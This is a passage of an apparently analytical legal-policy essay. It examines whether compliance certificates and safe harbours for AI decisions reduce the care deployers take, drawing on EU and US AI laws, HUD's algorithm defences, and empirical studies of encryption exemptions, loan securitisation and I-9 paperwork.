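The evidence so far concerns what courts say the law is. *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) examined how judges reason when an employer has impressive procedures, using a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. None of the discrimination statutes explicitly required employers to have grievance procedures, formal evaluations or anti-harassment policies, so judges had no general duty to treat such measures as proof of compliance.

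For each opinion, the researchers recorded whether the judge mentioned such procedures, whether the judge treated them as relevant to the question of discrimination, and whether the judge deferred to them. Judges deferred if they inferred from the procedures that the employer had not discriminated, without examining whether the procedures were adequate. Over the period, as the procedures became more common, judges more often treated them as relevant and more often deferred to them. Judges were most likely to defer when the employee had little clout and when the law required them to decide something nobody could observe directly, such as the employer's intent.

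*When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) used the same data to examine who won. Employers were much more likely to win when the judge deferred. This does not seem to be explained by conservative judges both deferring more and favouring employers, since the analysis took account of judges' politics and found a stronger link between deference and employer victories among liberal judges.

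This doesn't prove that deference caused the victories. Judges write their opinions after deciding who should win, so a judge who favoured the employer might mention its grievance procedure only to support the result. Employers with good procedures may also have discriminated less. And in 1998 the Supreme Court made anti-harassment procedures legally relevant in some harassment cases, so the law required some of the attention judges paid to them. Those rulings can't explain the whole pattern, however, because judges deferred even more in cases about intentional discrimination, where the rulings did not apply.

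These findings conflict less with the survey by Hurwitz and Lu than they might seem to. A judge can accept that compliance is never conclusive and still find it persuasive every time. The two studies also cover different kinds of dispute. In a lawsuit over a dose, the patient can point to the blood test that the hospital ignored, so the judge has better evidence than the certificate. Someone whom an AI system has rejected for a job or a flat has to show why the system rejected them, which is much harder to observe. Judges are therefore more likely to defer to certificates in cases about hiring, housing and lending than in cases about prescriptions.

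The analogy with certificates is still loose. A grievance procedure covers a whole organisation, which can easily set one up and never use it, while a certificate concerns one decision and rests on evidence that others can check. A certificate showing that a hiring system didn't use an applicant's race might deserve real weight on that point. But a judge could wrongly take it to show that the system didn't discriminate at all, even if it relied on postcodes that closely track race.

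### The European Union

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats compliance and non-compliance differently. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products whether or not they were careless, and it covers software, including AI systems. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. It applies to products that reach the market after that date, while the 1985 directive continues to govern earlier ones.

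Under the new directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If an injured person shows that the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, the court presumes that the product was defective, and the manufacturer can try to rebut that presumption. The court does not presume that a product was safe because the manufacturer complied. It considers safety requirements along with all other circumstances, such as how people can be expected to use the product.

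Under the directive, compliance is a complete defence only when the legal requirement itself caused the defect. A vendor could escape liability if a law forced it to use a dosing formula that was dangerous for people with weak kidneys, but not if the law merely failed to mention kidneys. A certificate would therefore do little to reduce the vendor's liability for harm the certificate doesn't cover.

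A vendor's log of every certificate could also help the injured person. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, which might include such a log. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.

The directive has less effect on deployers because it applies mainly to manufacturers, importers and others in the supply chain. A hospital that only uses an AI system would normally face claims under national negligence law, though it could become liable as the manufacturer if it substantially modified the system. The directive covers only death, injury, and damage to property or data, so an applicant refused a loan because of a faulty AI decision would have to rely on other laws, such as those against discrimination.

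### What deployers believe

Hurwitz and Lu warn that firms may assume, often mistakenly, that regulatory compliance will protect them from lawsuits. They suspect that many AI companies want standards partly for that protection. They cite no survey of what firms believe, so this is an informed impression.

Research on employment suggests how a belief that compliance protects against liability could spread. Krieger and colleagues cite earlier work showing that employers' lawyers assured their clients that formal procedures would protect them from discrimination claims. Employees and their lawyers could come to believe this too, and decide that a lawsuit would be too difficult or expensive. The belief would then partly come true, because if patients don't sue when they think a certificate settles the matter, the hospital pays less for uncovered harm, whatever a court would have decided.

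In the two-task model, *b* is the saving the deployer expects from care over uncovered harm. If a hospital wrongly believes that its certificate will defeat half of all valid claims over doses, its *b* falls from 1 to 0.5, as it would under the blanket shield. If the two kinds of care are substitutes, the hospital then stops reviewing doses altogether. Its patients are no safer than if the legislature had granted the shield, although those who sue can still recover damages.

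Losing a lawsuit would correct a deployer that mistakes a certificate for a complete defence, but that could take years. Few injured patients sue, and companies often settle the most prominent cases before an appeals court can rule. Character.AI, for example, agreed in January 2026 to settle, on undisclosed terms, a lawsuit over the death of a teenager who had used its chatbot. Insurers and lawyers could correct deployers sooner by warning them that a certificate is only evidence. But a vendor selling certificates has a reason to let its customers overestimate the protection they provide.

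## What AI laws and bills give to those who comply

Courts seldom treat compliance as a complete defence, but a legislature can require them to. Few legislatures have done so for AI. The AI laws passed so far mostly reward compliance with smaller fines or easier dealings with the regulator, and leave injured people free to sue. The broadest protections have been proposed but not enacted. The table lists the protections roughly from weakest to strongest.

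| Measure | Who gets protection | From what | What they must show | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's 2026 law | Vendors and deployers | This law's own penalties, and no other claim | That they fixed a violation within 60 days of notice | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU data protection certification | Organisations that handle personal data | Part of a fine | An approved certificate for the kind of processing | In force |
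| EU AI Act, Article 40 | Mainly vendors | A finding that they broke requirements the standard covers | That the system meets an official standard | Being phased in |
| Colorado's 2024 law | Vendors and deployers | The state's claim that they took too little care over discrimination | Compliance with the law and state rules | Repealed before it took effect |
| Texas's AI law | Vendors and deployers | State penalties for banned uses of AI | That they found the violation themselves in an approved way | In force |
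| US housing proposal of 2019 | Landlords, lenders and insurers | Claims that a model had a discriminatory effect | One of three facts about the model | Dropped in 2020 |
| Illinois Senate Bill 3444 | Developers of the largest models | All liability for certain disasters, unless intentional or reckless | A published safety protocol and report | Not passed |

### No defence, or a smaller fine

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) says that complying with it is no defence to breaking any other law. It covers AI that materially influences decisions about jobs, housing, loans, insurance, education, health care and public benefits. A landlord that screens tenants with AI will have to give notice of it, explain a rejection within 30 days and, if the applicant asks, offer a human review where that is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have the power to overturn the decision, and must look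 at the primary evidence rather than simply default to the system's output. A landlord that does all this can still lose a discrimination lawsuit, so in the two-task model the law leaves *b*, the saving from care over uncovered harm, unchanged.

The law also limits how far vendors can shift liability onto their customers, which was the Future of Life Institute's complaint. In a discrimination case, the law assigns the vendor and the deployer each their share of the fault. A contract clause that makes one of them pay for the other's discrimination is void, with an exception for vendors whose system the deployer used in a way the vendor never intended. Most of the law's duties don't apply to a hospital's decisions about patients, because organisations covered by the federal health privacy law are largely exempt. That exemption doesn't protect the hospital from a patient's malpractice claim.

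The act's limited leniency goes to deployers that correct their mistakes. If the attorney general thinks a violation can be fixed, the deployer gets a notice and 60 days to fix it before any enforcement action. This doesn't apply to knowing or repeated violations, and the provision expires in 2030. Until then, a landlord that has overlooked a duty pays no penalty if it responds promptly to the notice, so the penalties give it little reason to look for mistakes before a notice arrives. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked Colorado, on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, to limit "knowing" and "repeated" to systemic or uncorrected failures, which would give more deployers a chance to correct violations before enforcement.

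Governor Jared Polis signed the law on 14 May 2026, but its start date of 1 January 2027 has been in some doubt. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a legal challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay it, and Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that enforcement was suspended. But the state's October draft rules kept the January date, and Zweifel-Keegan (2026) still gave it in *A view from DC*, published on 20 November.

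The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives a certificate slightly more weight. An accredited body or a regulator can certify that an organisation's processing of personal data meets approved criteria, for up to three years at a time. The certificate does not reduce the organisation's responsibility for obeying the law (Article 42(4)), and people harmed by a violation can still claim compensation. But regulators must consider approved certification when they set a fine (Article 83), even if the violation concerns something the certificate doesn't cover. A bank with certified data security that misuses customers' data in some other way could therefore ask for a lower fine, although the regulator might well refuse. So even this weak protection could lower *b* a little.

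In California, compliance work can count against the company that did it. Since October 2025, the state's employment rules have made evidence of anti-bias testing relevant when a job applicant claims that an automated system discriminated. That evidence includes the quality, scope and recency of the tests, their results and the employer's response. An employer that ran a narrow test years ago gets little help, and one that found a problem and ignored it may be worse off for having tested. The rules reward care that a certificate would not show, but they may also discourage employers from testing, as Papakonstantinou and colleagues warned. Another California law, in force since January 2026, stops companies from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

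### Presumptions that end where the standard ends

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires vendors of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, to manage risks, use suitable data, keep logs, allow human oversight and make the system accurate and secure. European standards bodies turn these requirements into technical standards, called *harmonised standards* once the EU has officially listed them. Under Article 40, a system that meets such a standard is presumed to meet the Act's requirements, but only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements". A system that meets only a standard on data quality is therefore not presumed to meet the requirement for human oversight. Under Article 42, cybersecurity certificates have the same limited effect.

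This is close to the limit that supporters of the third view want, but it separates one requirement from another better than it separates the risks within a single requirement. Suppose an accuracy standard required vendors of a medical system to measure its average error across all patients. A system could pass while giving dangerous doses to the few patients with weak kidneys, and the vendor would argue that the presumption applied because the standard covered accuracy. How much care the presumption preserves therefore depends on how finely the standard's writers divide up the risks.

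The presumption has little effect on deployers, for two reasons. It concerns compliance with the Act, not compensation for injuries. It also covers only the requirements for the system itself, and the deployer's own duties are in a different part of the Act. A hospital that bought a system presumed to comply would still have duties such as following the instructions, assigning competent people to oversee the system and monitoring its operation.

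The Act contains one true safe harbour. A company that tests a system in an official *regulatory sandbox*, a supervised trial, can't be fined under the Act for violations during the trial if it keeps to the agreed plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. The company is still liable for damage to other people, so the protection resembles Utah's arrangement with Doctronic.

Vendors have had little chance to use Article 40 for high-risk systems. The standards bodies missed their original April 2025 deadline. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

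Colorado once planned a presumption too. The law that the Colorado General Assembly (2024) passed required vendors to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable discrimination by high-risk systems. If a vendor had complied with its section of the law and the attorney general's rules, a court would presume that it had taken that care. Deployers had a similar presumption. The vendor's presumption was rather circular, because the section it had to comply with was the one that required reasonable care. The presumption also applied only in cases brought by the attorney general, so a rejected tenant suing under older discrimination law would not have had to overcome it.

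The state replaced its 2024 law before putting it into practice. The privacy think tank FPF (2026) notes that the replacement removes both the presumption and the affirmative defences. The 2024 law would have been a useful test of whether a presumption changes how much care deployers take.

### Texas and the reward for finding a violation

People often describe the Texas law, in force since January 2026, as a safe harbour for following a recognised risk framework. The protection is narrower than that. The law bans a short list of uses, such as building or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage people to harm themselves. A company that has broken one of these bans escapes liability under the law if it discovered the violation in one of four ways:

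- through feedback from someone who believed there was a violation;
- through testing, including deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave;
- by following guidelines from a state agency;
- through its own internal review, if it substantially complies with a recognised framework, such as the generative AI profile from the US standards agency NIST.

A company that adopts the framework but never looks for problems gets nothing from this defence. The defence depends on what the company's procedures find, whereas most protections depend only on having procedures. If a similar rule covered negligent injuries, a hospital would have a reason to study its near misses rather than avoid looking at them.

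The Texas rule probably does little of this, because the main bans require intent. Testing will seldom reveal an intent to discriminate that the company didn't already know about, unless some of its staff hid it. The harms that testing uncovers are mostly accidental, like the overdose of a patient with failing kidneys, and the law leaves those to ordinary negligence claims. Only the attorney general can bring a case under the Texas law, so the defence doesn't affect what the hospital expects to pay the patient.

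### Immunity for the largest harms

The strongest protection in any of these AI bills is in Illinois Senate Bill 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*. A developer of a *frontier model* that had published a safety protocol and a report would not be liable for *critical harms* unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. Frontier models are those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations or at a computing cost above $100 million. Critical harms are death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage, caused by a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by an AI acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

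The developer has to do little to meet the conditions. Its protocol has to summarise how it tests for danger, what results would concern it, what it would do about them, and how it secures and monitors the model. The developer chooses the tests and thresholds, and may redact the document to protect trade secrets or security. The report has to summarise the test results, but they don't have to be good. The developer must have followed its protocol before releasing the model, but no condition requires it to do so afterwards. A developer that later cut back its monitoring would therefore keep its immunity unless a court found it reckless.

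The threshold can also reduce a developer's liability when more people are hurt. Suppose a frontier model runs prescribing agents at many hospitals with no human review, and the developer carelessly lets a fault through. If 99 patients are seriously injured and each could recover $5 million, the developer faces claims of up to $495 million. If 100 are injured, and the fault would have been criminal negligence in a human doctor, it might owe nothing. The law would therefore give developers no reason to spend more on preventing the very worst accidents than it takes to avoid recklessness. Ball's proposal would let legislators do the reverse and weaken the protection as the harm grows.

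One counterargument is that the bill would remove less of the incentive to take care than it seems to, because no developer could pay for an enormous disaster anyway. This argument is much stronger for a $500 billion catastrophe than for the $500 million one in the example, which the largest developers could afford.

Illinois considered a bill, SB 3444, that would have shielded AI firms from liability for mass casualties if they published safety documents. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported it, but the Senate sent it back to its Assignments committee on 22 May 2026, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) status page. In July the state enacted a different bill, SB 315. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains that it makes Illinois the first US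 state to require independent safety audits of frontier models, from January 2027. Developers face civil penalties if they fail to obtain the audits or to report serious incidents, though only the attorney general can enforce the law, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

California may have gone further towards offering legal protection in exchange for certification. SB 813, as first proposed, would have given developers some protection in injury lawsuits if a licensed private body had certified their models. Mills reported in October 2026 that California had enacted the bill that year, after its backers had set out to revise it. The early drafts are therefore a poor guide to what certified developers now get.

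Two 2025 bills in Congress take opposite approaches, and neither appears to have become law. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would give AI developers immunity when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses their product to serve a client. The developer would have to publish how the model works and where it fails. It would lose the immunity if it failed to update that information within 30 days of discovering a serious new fault and the omission caused the harm. A patient with failing kidneys who was given the wrong dose could still sue the doctor, but usually not the developer. This would give the doctor more reason to check doses, since nobody else would share the damages. But the developer may be better placed to fix a fault that affects thousands of doctors.

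The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue over defective ones in federal court. The White House has leaned towards protecting developers. In March 2026 it asked Congress to stop states from penalising developers for other people's unlawful use of their models. Developers would get this protection without having to earn it through a certificate or anything else, so states would have less to offer them in exchange for taking care.

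### The housing department's algorithm defence

US agencies have come closest to protecting deployers for using a certified model in housing. Under the Fair Housing Act, a landlord or lender can be liable for a practice that puts a group such as Black applicants at an unjustified disadvantage, even if nobody intended it. Lawyers call this *disparate impact*. Under 2013 rules from the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), the applicant must first prove the effect. The landlord must then show that the practice is necessary for a legitimate purpose, and the applicant can still win by showing that a less discriminatory practice would serve that purpose.

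In August 2019, HUD (2019) proposed three new defences for anyone whose algorithm was the alleged cause. A landlord could defeat the claim by showing any one of the following:

- None of the model's important inputs was a substitute or close proxy for race or another protected characteristic, and the model predicted credit risk or something similar.
- A recognised third party that sets industry standards produced or maintained the model, the landlord did not choose its inputs or methods, and the landlord used it as intended.
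- A neutral third party had examined the model and found it statistically sound, accurate and free of close proxies.

Each defence HUD offered to users of models was "complete". HUD explained that models can help lenders extend credit to people they have neglected, and that a landlord using somebody else's model may not know what is in it and so can't defend it. It added that a successful lawsuit against one landlord would remove the model only from that business, while a lawsuit against the model's maker could fix it for the whole industry.

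The first and third defences depended on examining a model's inputs. Upturn (2019), a group that works on technology and civil rights, objected that an investigator can't find discriminatory effects from the inputs alone, and would also need the design documents, training data, code and test results. Suppose, for example, that a model uses two facts about each applicant, whether they moved recently and whether they have a phone contract, and that each is true of half the people in each of two racial groups. Neither fact alone reveals anything about race. But if both or neither are true of each person in one group, and exactly one is true of each person in the other, the two facts together identify race perfectly. Real data are never this neat, but a model with hundreds of inputs can detect weaker versions of the same pattern. In the terms used for certificates, the certified constraint is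 that no input is a close proxy, and the uncovered harm is discrimination through a combination of inputs.

The second defence was worse for care, because it didn't require the model's results to be accurate, let alone fair. A landlord who noticed that the model rejected too many Black applicants and had its inputs changed could have lost the defence, because it didn't cover anyone who determined the inputs. The safest course legally would have been to buy a standard product and not change it. HUD's explanation allowed applicants to respond, for instance by showing that the landlord had misused the model or that the third party wasn't neutral, but the text of the rule didn't state those responses.

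Upturn called the defences "blanket safe harbors based on vague or superficial criteria". HUD had refused insurers a safe harbour in 2016, saying it could not define one precisely enough to avoid arguments about its scope in every case. The proposal drew 45,758 comments. HUD dropped the three defences in September 2020, concluding that they would probably have been "unnecessarily broad in their effect" and that it was too early to write rules for algorithms (HUD, 2020).

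HUD replaced them with a defence based partly on results. A lender accused of rejecting too many applicants from one group could point to the default rate among those it had accepted. If they defaulted at least as often as similar borrowers from other groups, the lender had not held them to an unnecessarily strict standard. This is a better test than a list of inputs, but averages can mislead. Suppose a lender accepts applicants from group A only if their risk of default is below 6%, but accepts those from group B with a risk of up to 10%. If everyone it accepts from A has a 5% risk, while 80% of those from B have a 1% risk and the rest 9%, borrowers from A default more often on average (5% against 2.6%). The lender passes, although it rejected people from A who were safer than some it accepted from B. A court could avoid this mistake by reading HUD's word "similarly" to mean that only borrowers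 near the cut-off should be compared.

This version never took effect either. HUD (2026) recounts that a federal court in Massachusetts blocked it on 25 October 2020, the day before it was due to start, and that HUD restored the 2013 rules in 2023. In January 2026, under an executive order against disparate-impact liability, HUD proposed to delete those rules and leave the matter to the courts. The proposal was still not final in August, when a supplement from HUD (2026) reopened it for comment and added cuts to HUD's rules for organisations that receive federal housing money. Deleting the rules would not by itself end disparate-impact lawsuits, because the Supreme Court recognised them under the Act in 2015. But if they became rarer, landlords would have less reason to test their models, certified or not.

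Nobody can say how landlords would have behaved under the defences proposed in 2019. The proposal is a closer analogy to decision certificates than most, since it concerned AI decisions about individuals and would have let a deployer rely on somebody else's check. The main difference is that the check would have covered the model rather than each decision, so one validation could have protected a landlord against claims over thousands of rejections.

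### Protection for a single decision

None of these laws and bills attaches protection to a certificate for a single AI decision, and no other law is known to do so. Colorado's 2026 law has a small provision that applies to individual decisions. A lender that sends a rejected applicant the notice required by federal credit law also meets Colorado's duty to give notice of that decision, as long as the notice contains the information Colorado requires. This saves the lender from sending a second letter but has no bearing on whether the rejection was fair.

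A deployer could still use decision certificates under the existing laws. Colorado will require deployers to keep records for at least three years showing that they complied, and those records could include a log of certificates. A Texas company could search its log for violations during an internal review. An employer in California could offer its certificates alongside its bias tests, but an applicant could answer that a certificate for each rejection doesn't show how the rejections were distributed across racial groups.

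## Evidence from protections that cover one precaution or one transaction

Some older protections resemble a certificate more closely than most AI laws do. Each spared an organisation a legal duty, a penalty or a financial loss if it took one specified precaution or if a single transaction passed a set test. Researchers have studied how much other care was still taken by hospitals that encrypted patient records, lenders that could sell on their loans, and employers that completed the paperwork for each new worker.

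### Encrypted patient records

During the 2000s, most American states began to require organisations to tell people about breaches of their personal data. By the end of 2008, 26 states had a blanket exemption for encrypted data, which can be read only with a secret key or password. A hospital covered by such a law did not have to tell patients about a breach of encrypted records even if the thief also had the key. Other states offered no exemption, or withdrew it if the thief had the key.

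Encryption corresponds to a certified constraint. It doesn't stop an employee with proper access from selling patients' details, or a careless one from giving away the password. In August 2006, a thief stole a laptop holding records on 28,400 patients from the car of a nurse at a Detroit hospital. The nurse had kept the username and password with the laptop.

Miller and Tucker (2011), in *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data*, tested whether hospitals that adopted encryption had fewer breaches. They followed 4,325 US hospitals from 2005 to 2008. An annual survey recorded whether each hospital used encryption, and volunteers at the Open Security Foundation gathered breach reports from the news and public-records requests. In an average year, 1.9% of the hospitals had a publicised breach.

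Hospitals with encryption had more breaches, with a gap of 1.2 percentage points after controlling for state and year. Much of this gap arose because hospitals with more patients and more elaborate computer systems encrypt more often and have more data to lose. When Miller and Tucker also controlled for each hospital's size, finances and software, the gap shrank to 0.4 points (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.65). Unmeasured differences might shrink it further.

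They dealt with this problem by using the state exemptions, because a blanket exemption gives a hospital a reason to encrypt that is unrelated to how risky its own data are. In states that passed one, the share of hospitals using encryption rose from 38% to 52%, compared with 50% to 54% in states whose breach laws had no blanket exemption. The estimate based on this difference was larger, at 1.5 points, with a confidence interval from 1.0 to 1.9.

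The table gives the estimated change, in percentage points, in the yearly chance of a publicised breach for a hospital with encryption. The last column comes from a further check that compares each hospital with itself over time. Asterisks mark estimates that Miller and Tucker report as statistically significant.

| Cause of breach | Average yearly rate | Compared with similar hospitals | Using state exemptions | Compared with itself over time |
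|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 1.9% | +0.40* | +1.5* | +1.67* |
| Lost equipment | 0.66% | +0.08* | +0.26 | +0.67* |
| Theft | 0.79% | +0.01 | +0.61 | +0.25 |
| Fraud | 0.37% | less than +0.001* | +0.14* | +0.74* |

All three methods show more breaches overall, but their estimates for each cause differ. The estimate for fraud ranges from almost zero to 0.74 points. About half the hospitals used encryption, so the higher figure, taken literally, would mean that hospitals without it had almost no publicised fraud. Theft has the largest estimate in the method that uses state exemptions, but that estimate isn't statistically significant. The overall increase is therefore better supported than any explanation of its cause.

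Miller and Tucker suggest that staff become careless with equipment when they believe the data on it are safe, and that hospitals become complacent about who can open the records. They call this speculative because they had no data on how staff behaved.

Several checks support the main result:

- States that later passed breach laws had about the same rate of breaches beforehand (1.6%) as states that never did (1.9%).
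- Some breach laws left hospitals out. In those states, an encryption exemption gave hospitals no extra push to encrypt, which suggests that the exemption itself drove the increase elsewhere.
- Some breaches came to light only because a state published them in an official database. Leaving these out lowers the estimate from 1.5 points to 1.2.

Under-reporting should also work against the result, since a hospital with an exemption could keep a breach quiet.

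The size of the effect is much less certain. The estimate that uses state exemptions is nearly four times the one from similar hospitals, and their confidence intervals don't overlap. An earlier version of the paper used a simpler statistical method and got effects too large to be plausible. Miller and Tucker suggest that the difference between the two estimates may be real, because hospitals that encrypt to gain a legal advantage may do it less thoroughly than hospitals that want to protect their patients.

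The method also assumes that an exemption affects breaches only by leading hospitals to encrypt. But an exemption could directly make hospitals less careful, because they would lose less from a breach. The estimate of encryption's effect would then be flawed. This matters less for the question about certificates, since a certificate that brought legal protection would have both effects.

The study has two other limits. Hospitals reported only whether they used encryption, so one that encrypted its central database but not its nurses' laptops counted the same as one that encrypted everything. The study also measures how often breaches became public, not how much harm they did, and a lost laptop full of unreadable files may hurt nobody. If half of hospitals encrypt and the average breach rate is 1.9%, a gap of 1.5 percentage points implies rates of about 1.15% without encryption and 2.65% with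 it. Encryption would still reduce total harm if the average breach at an encrypted hospital did less than 43% as much damage as one elsewhere. With a gap of 0.4 points, the threshold is about 81%.

Under a blanket exemption, a hospital that encrypts doesn't have to announce a breach, so a breach brings it less bad publicity and fewer angry patients. In the two-task model, this lowers *b*, the saving from care over uncovered harm, and the model predicts more breaches when *b* falls. The attention channel also predicts more breaches, even if *b* doesn't change. Comparing encrypted hospitals in states with and without a blanket exemption would help to separate the two explanations, but Miller and Tucker don't report that comparison.

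The hospitals may also have overestimated their protection. News coverage of nine of the breaches mentioned a consumer lawsuit, and all nine happened at hospitals with encryption.

This is one of the closest analogies to a decision certificate because the protection depended on a single precaution and applied even when that precaution had failed. But it covered a hospital's stored data in general rather than one decision, and it removed a duty to notify patients rather than their right to compensation.

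### Loans just above a credit-score line

A mortgage lender that sells a loan to investors passes on most of the risk that the borrower will stop paying. In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, American lenders sold most of their *subprime* loans, which are loans to riskier borrowers, and banks packaged them into securities, a process called *securitisation*.

*Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2010) examined how securitization affected the care lenders took in checking applicants, using more than a million home-purchase loans made between 2001 and 2006. Investors judged borrowers largely by their FICO score, a number calculated from a person's credit history, and were wary of scores below 620. A borrower with a score of 621 is hardly safer than one with 619, but a lender could sell the 621 borrower's loan more easily.

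The researchers focused on *low-documentation* loans, for which borrowers gave no proof of income. Lenders had securitised more than twice as many of these just above 620 as just below it. The loans above the line should have been very slightly safer, but borrowers defaulted on them within two years at a rate 10–25% higher than the average of 5%, or about 0.5 to 1 percentage point higher. Interest rates, loan sizes and other recorded features did not jump at 620, so Keys and colleagues concluded that lenders had checked applicants above the line less carefully.

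In an earlier version of the paper, Keys and colleagues explain how this could happen. They distinguish *hard* information, such as a credit score, which a lender can pass on to an investor, from *soft* information, such as what the lender has learned from earlier dealings with the borrower. Collecting soft information takes effort that the investor can't observe. Suppose extra checks reduce the chance of losing $100,000 on a loan by one percentage point. They are worth $1,000 to a lender that will keep the loan, but only $200 to one with an 80% chance of selling it, so *b* in the model falls by four-fifths.

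For loans with full proof of income, the line was 600, and lenders again securitised about twice as many loans just above it as just below it. But the default rate did not differ significantly between the two sides. Keys and colleagues think this is because full documents leave less for a lender to find out for itself. If they are right, a certificate that records most of what matters about a decision leaves a deployer less to neglect when *b* falls.

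*Securitization and Moral Hazard*, a 2011 working paper by Bubb and Kaufman, offers a different explanation for the jump in defaults. In the 1990s, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two big government-sponsored buyers of mortgages, told lenders to use credit-score cutoffs to decide how closely to examine an applicant. The rule then spread through the software that lenders used to process applications. On this account, lenders examined applicants with scores below 620 more closely because they were following the rule, whether or not they expected to sell the loan, so defaults would jump at 620 even if lenders kept every loan.

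If easier sales caused the careless checking, the share of loans that lenders sold should rise sharply at 620; the other explanation does not require this. Keys and colleagues' main data contained only loans that lenders had sold, so they could not show whether it did. Bubb and Kaufman used data that included unsold loans and found jumps at 620 and 660 in both the number of loans and the default rate, but no matching jump in the share sold.

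Keys and colleagues replied in a paper of their own, which Bubb and Kaufman summarise. They argued that there were two separate markets, one supplying Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and one supplying private buyers, and that only private buyers followed the 620 rule. Mixing the two markets would then hide the jump in sales to private buyers. Bubb and Kaufman answered with several facts:

- At least 18% of the loans in their main sample for 2003–2007 had belonged at different times to both kinds of buyer, so the markets overlapped.
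- Among loans too large for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy, defaults still jumped without any jump in the share sold.
- Lenders still screened by the same lines in 2008 and 2009, after private buyers had left the market.

The two sides also disagree about New Jersey's and Georgia's laws against abusive lending. Keys and colleagues reported that these laws sharply reduced securitisation, and that the jump in defaults quickly returned after their repeal. Bubb and Kaufman found no effect on the share of loans sold, and pointed out that the laws aimed to reduce defaults directly.

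Bubb and Kaufman's evidence on large loans is hard to explain if ease of sale produced the jump, because the separate-markets reply doesn't apply to those loans. The jump at 620 is therefore weak evidence that a fall in *b* reduces care. Selling loans could still have made lenders less careful on both sides of 620.

Both sides agree that lenders looked less closely at applicants just above the line. If Bubb and Kaufman are right about why, a pass mark can reduce scrutiny even when *b* stays the same, because an organisation uses it to decide where to look. They regard such a rule as sensible, since close examination costs money and finds more problems among weaker applicants. A hospital might likewise tell its pharmacists to review only the prescriptions that failed a certificate check. That would save time, but it would be dangerous if prescriptions that passed were as likely as those that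 failed to contain a dose that put the patient at risk.

Bubb and Kaufman also describe how buyers kept giving lenders reasons to take care. Some contracts made a lender buy back loans that defaulted soon after the sale, and some large buyers audited lenders. A 2010 law required the lender or the firm packaging the loans to keep a 5% stake in them. All of these measures keep *b* above zero.

The analogy with decision certificates is close in form, because each loan passed or failed its own test. But the lender was relieved of financial risk, not given a legal safe harbour, and no statute barred anyone from suing it. The investor had also agreed to take over the risk, unlike a patient whose doctor prescribes the wrong dose.

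### Paperwork for each new worker

A US immigration law of 1986 created something like a certificate for each hiring decision. The law banned employers from knowingly employing people without permission to work in the United States. It also required them to look at every new worker's documents and list them on a form, the I-9. An employer that did this in good faith had a defence against the charge of knowingly hiring an unauthorised worker, even if the documents were false, as long as they looked genuine.

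In *Employer Sanctions Violations*, Calavita reported interviews from 1987 and 1988 with owners or hiring managers at 103 southern California firms in industries that relied on immigrant workers, including restaurants, hotels, construction and garment making. All but five of the firms routinely checked documents and completed the form. Yet 48% thought they employed unauthorised workers, and 11% volunteered that they had knowingly hired some since the law took effect. Four-fifths said the law had not changed the kind of workers they hired.

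Interviews with workers at the same firms produced similar findings. Thirty per cent of the workers were unauthorised at the time, and six said their employer had told them to obtain false papers. One personnel director admitted telling workers to "fix" obviously false documents, and explained that the form "takes a lot of responsibility off of me".

The immigration service was allowed to rebut the defence but seldom could. To prove that employers knew they were employing unauthorised workers, officers had to raid a workplace, identify those workers, and return later to find them still on the payroll. Otherwise, they needed sworn statements from workers whom the government was often about to deport. One official thought an employer should become suspicious of a document covered in "five tons of white-out". Employers also had at least three days' notice before an inspection of their forms.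 At one inspection that Calavita watched, the employer had completed many of the forms the day before.

The government punished poor paperwork more readily than knowing employment of unauthorised workers. By September 1989, it had recorded 39,594 violations, and 36,354 of them (92%) concerned paperwork. Employers therefore had a reason to take care over the form, which is *a* in the model, but once they had completed it they had almost no legal reason to find out whether the documents were real. This shows how little of *b* a rebuttable presumption may preserve when the other side can't get evidence.

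It is less clear that the defence caused the violations. Employers might have hired the same workers without it, because the law already posed little threat to them. In fiscal year 1988, the government completed 12,319 inspections among roughly seven million employers. The average fine after settlements was below $2,500. Even if every inspection had ended in a fine of that size, the average employer would have expected to pay about $4.40 a year. A third of the employers told Calavita that the government could not enforce the law.

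Care did not fall either. Before 1986, federal law allowed employers to hire unauthorised workers, so most had no legal reason to avoid doing so and *b* was already close to zero. The defence stopped a new law from raising *b* much above that. The percentages also don't describe American employers in general, because Calavita chose firms that depended on immigrant labour, partly from a list of workplaces that the government had raided in 1982.

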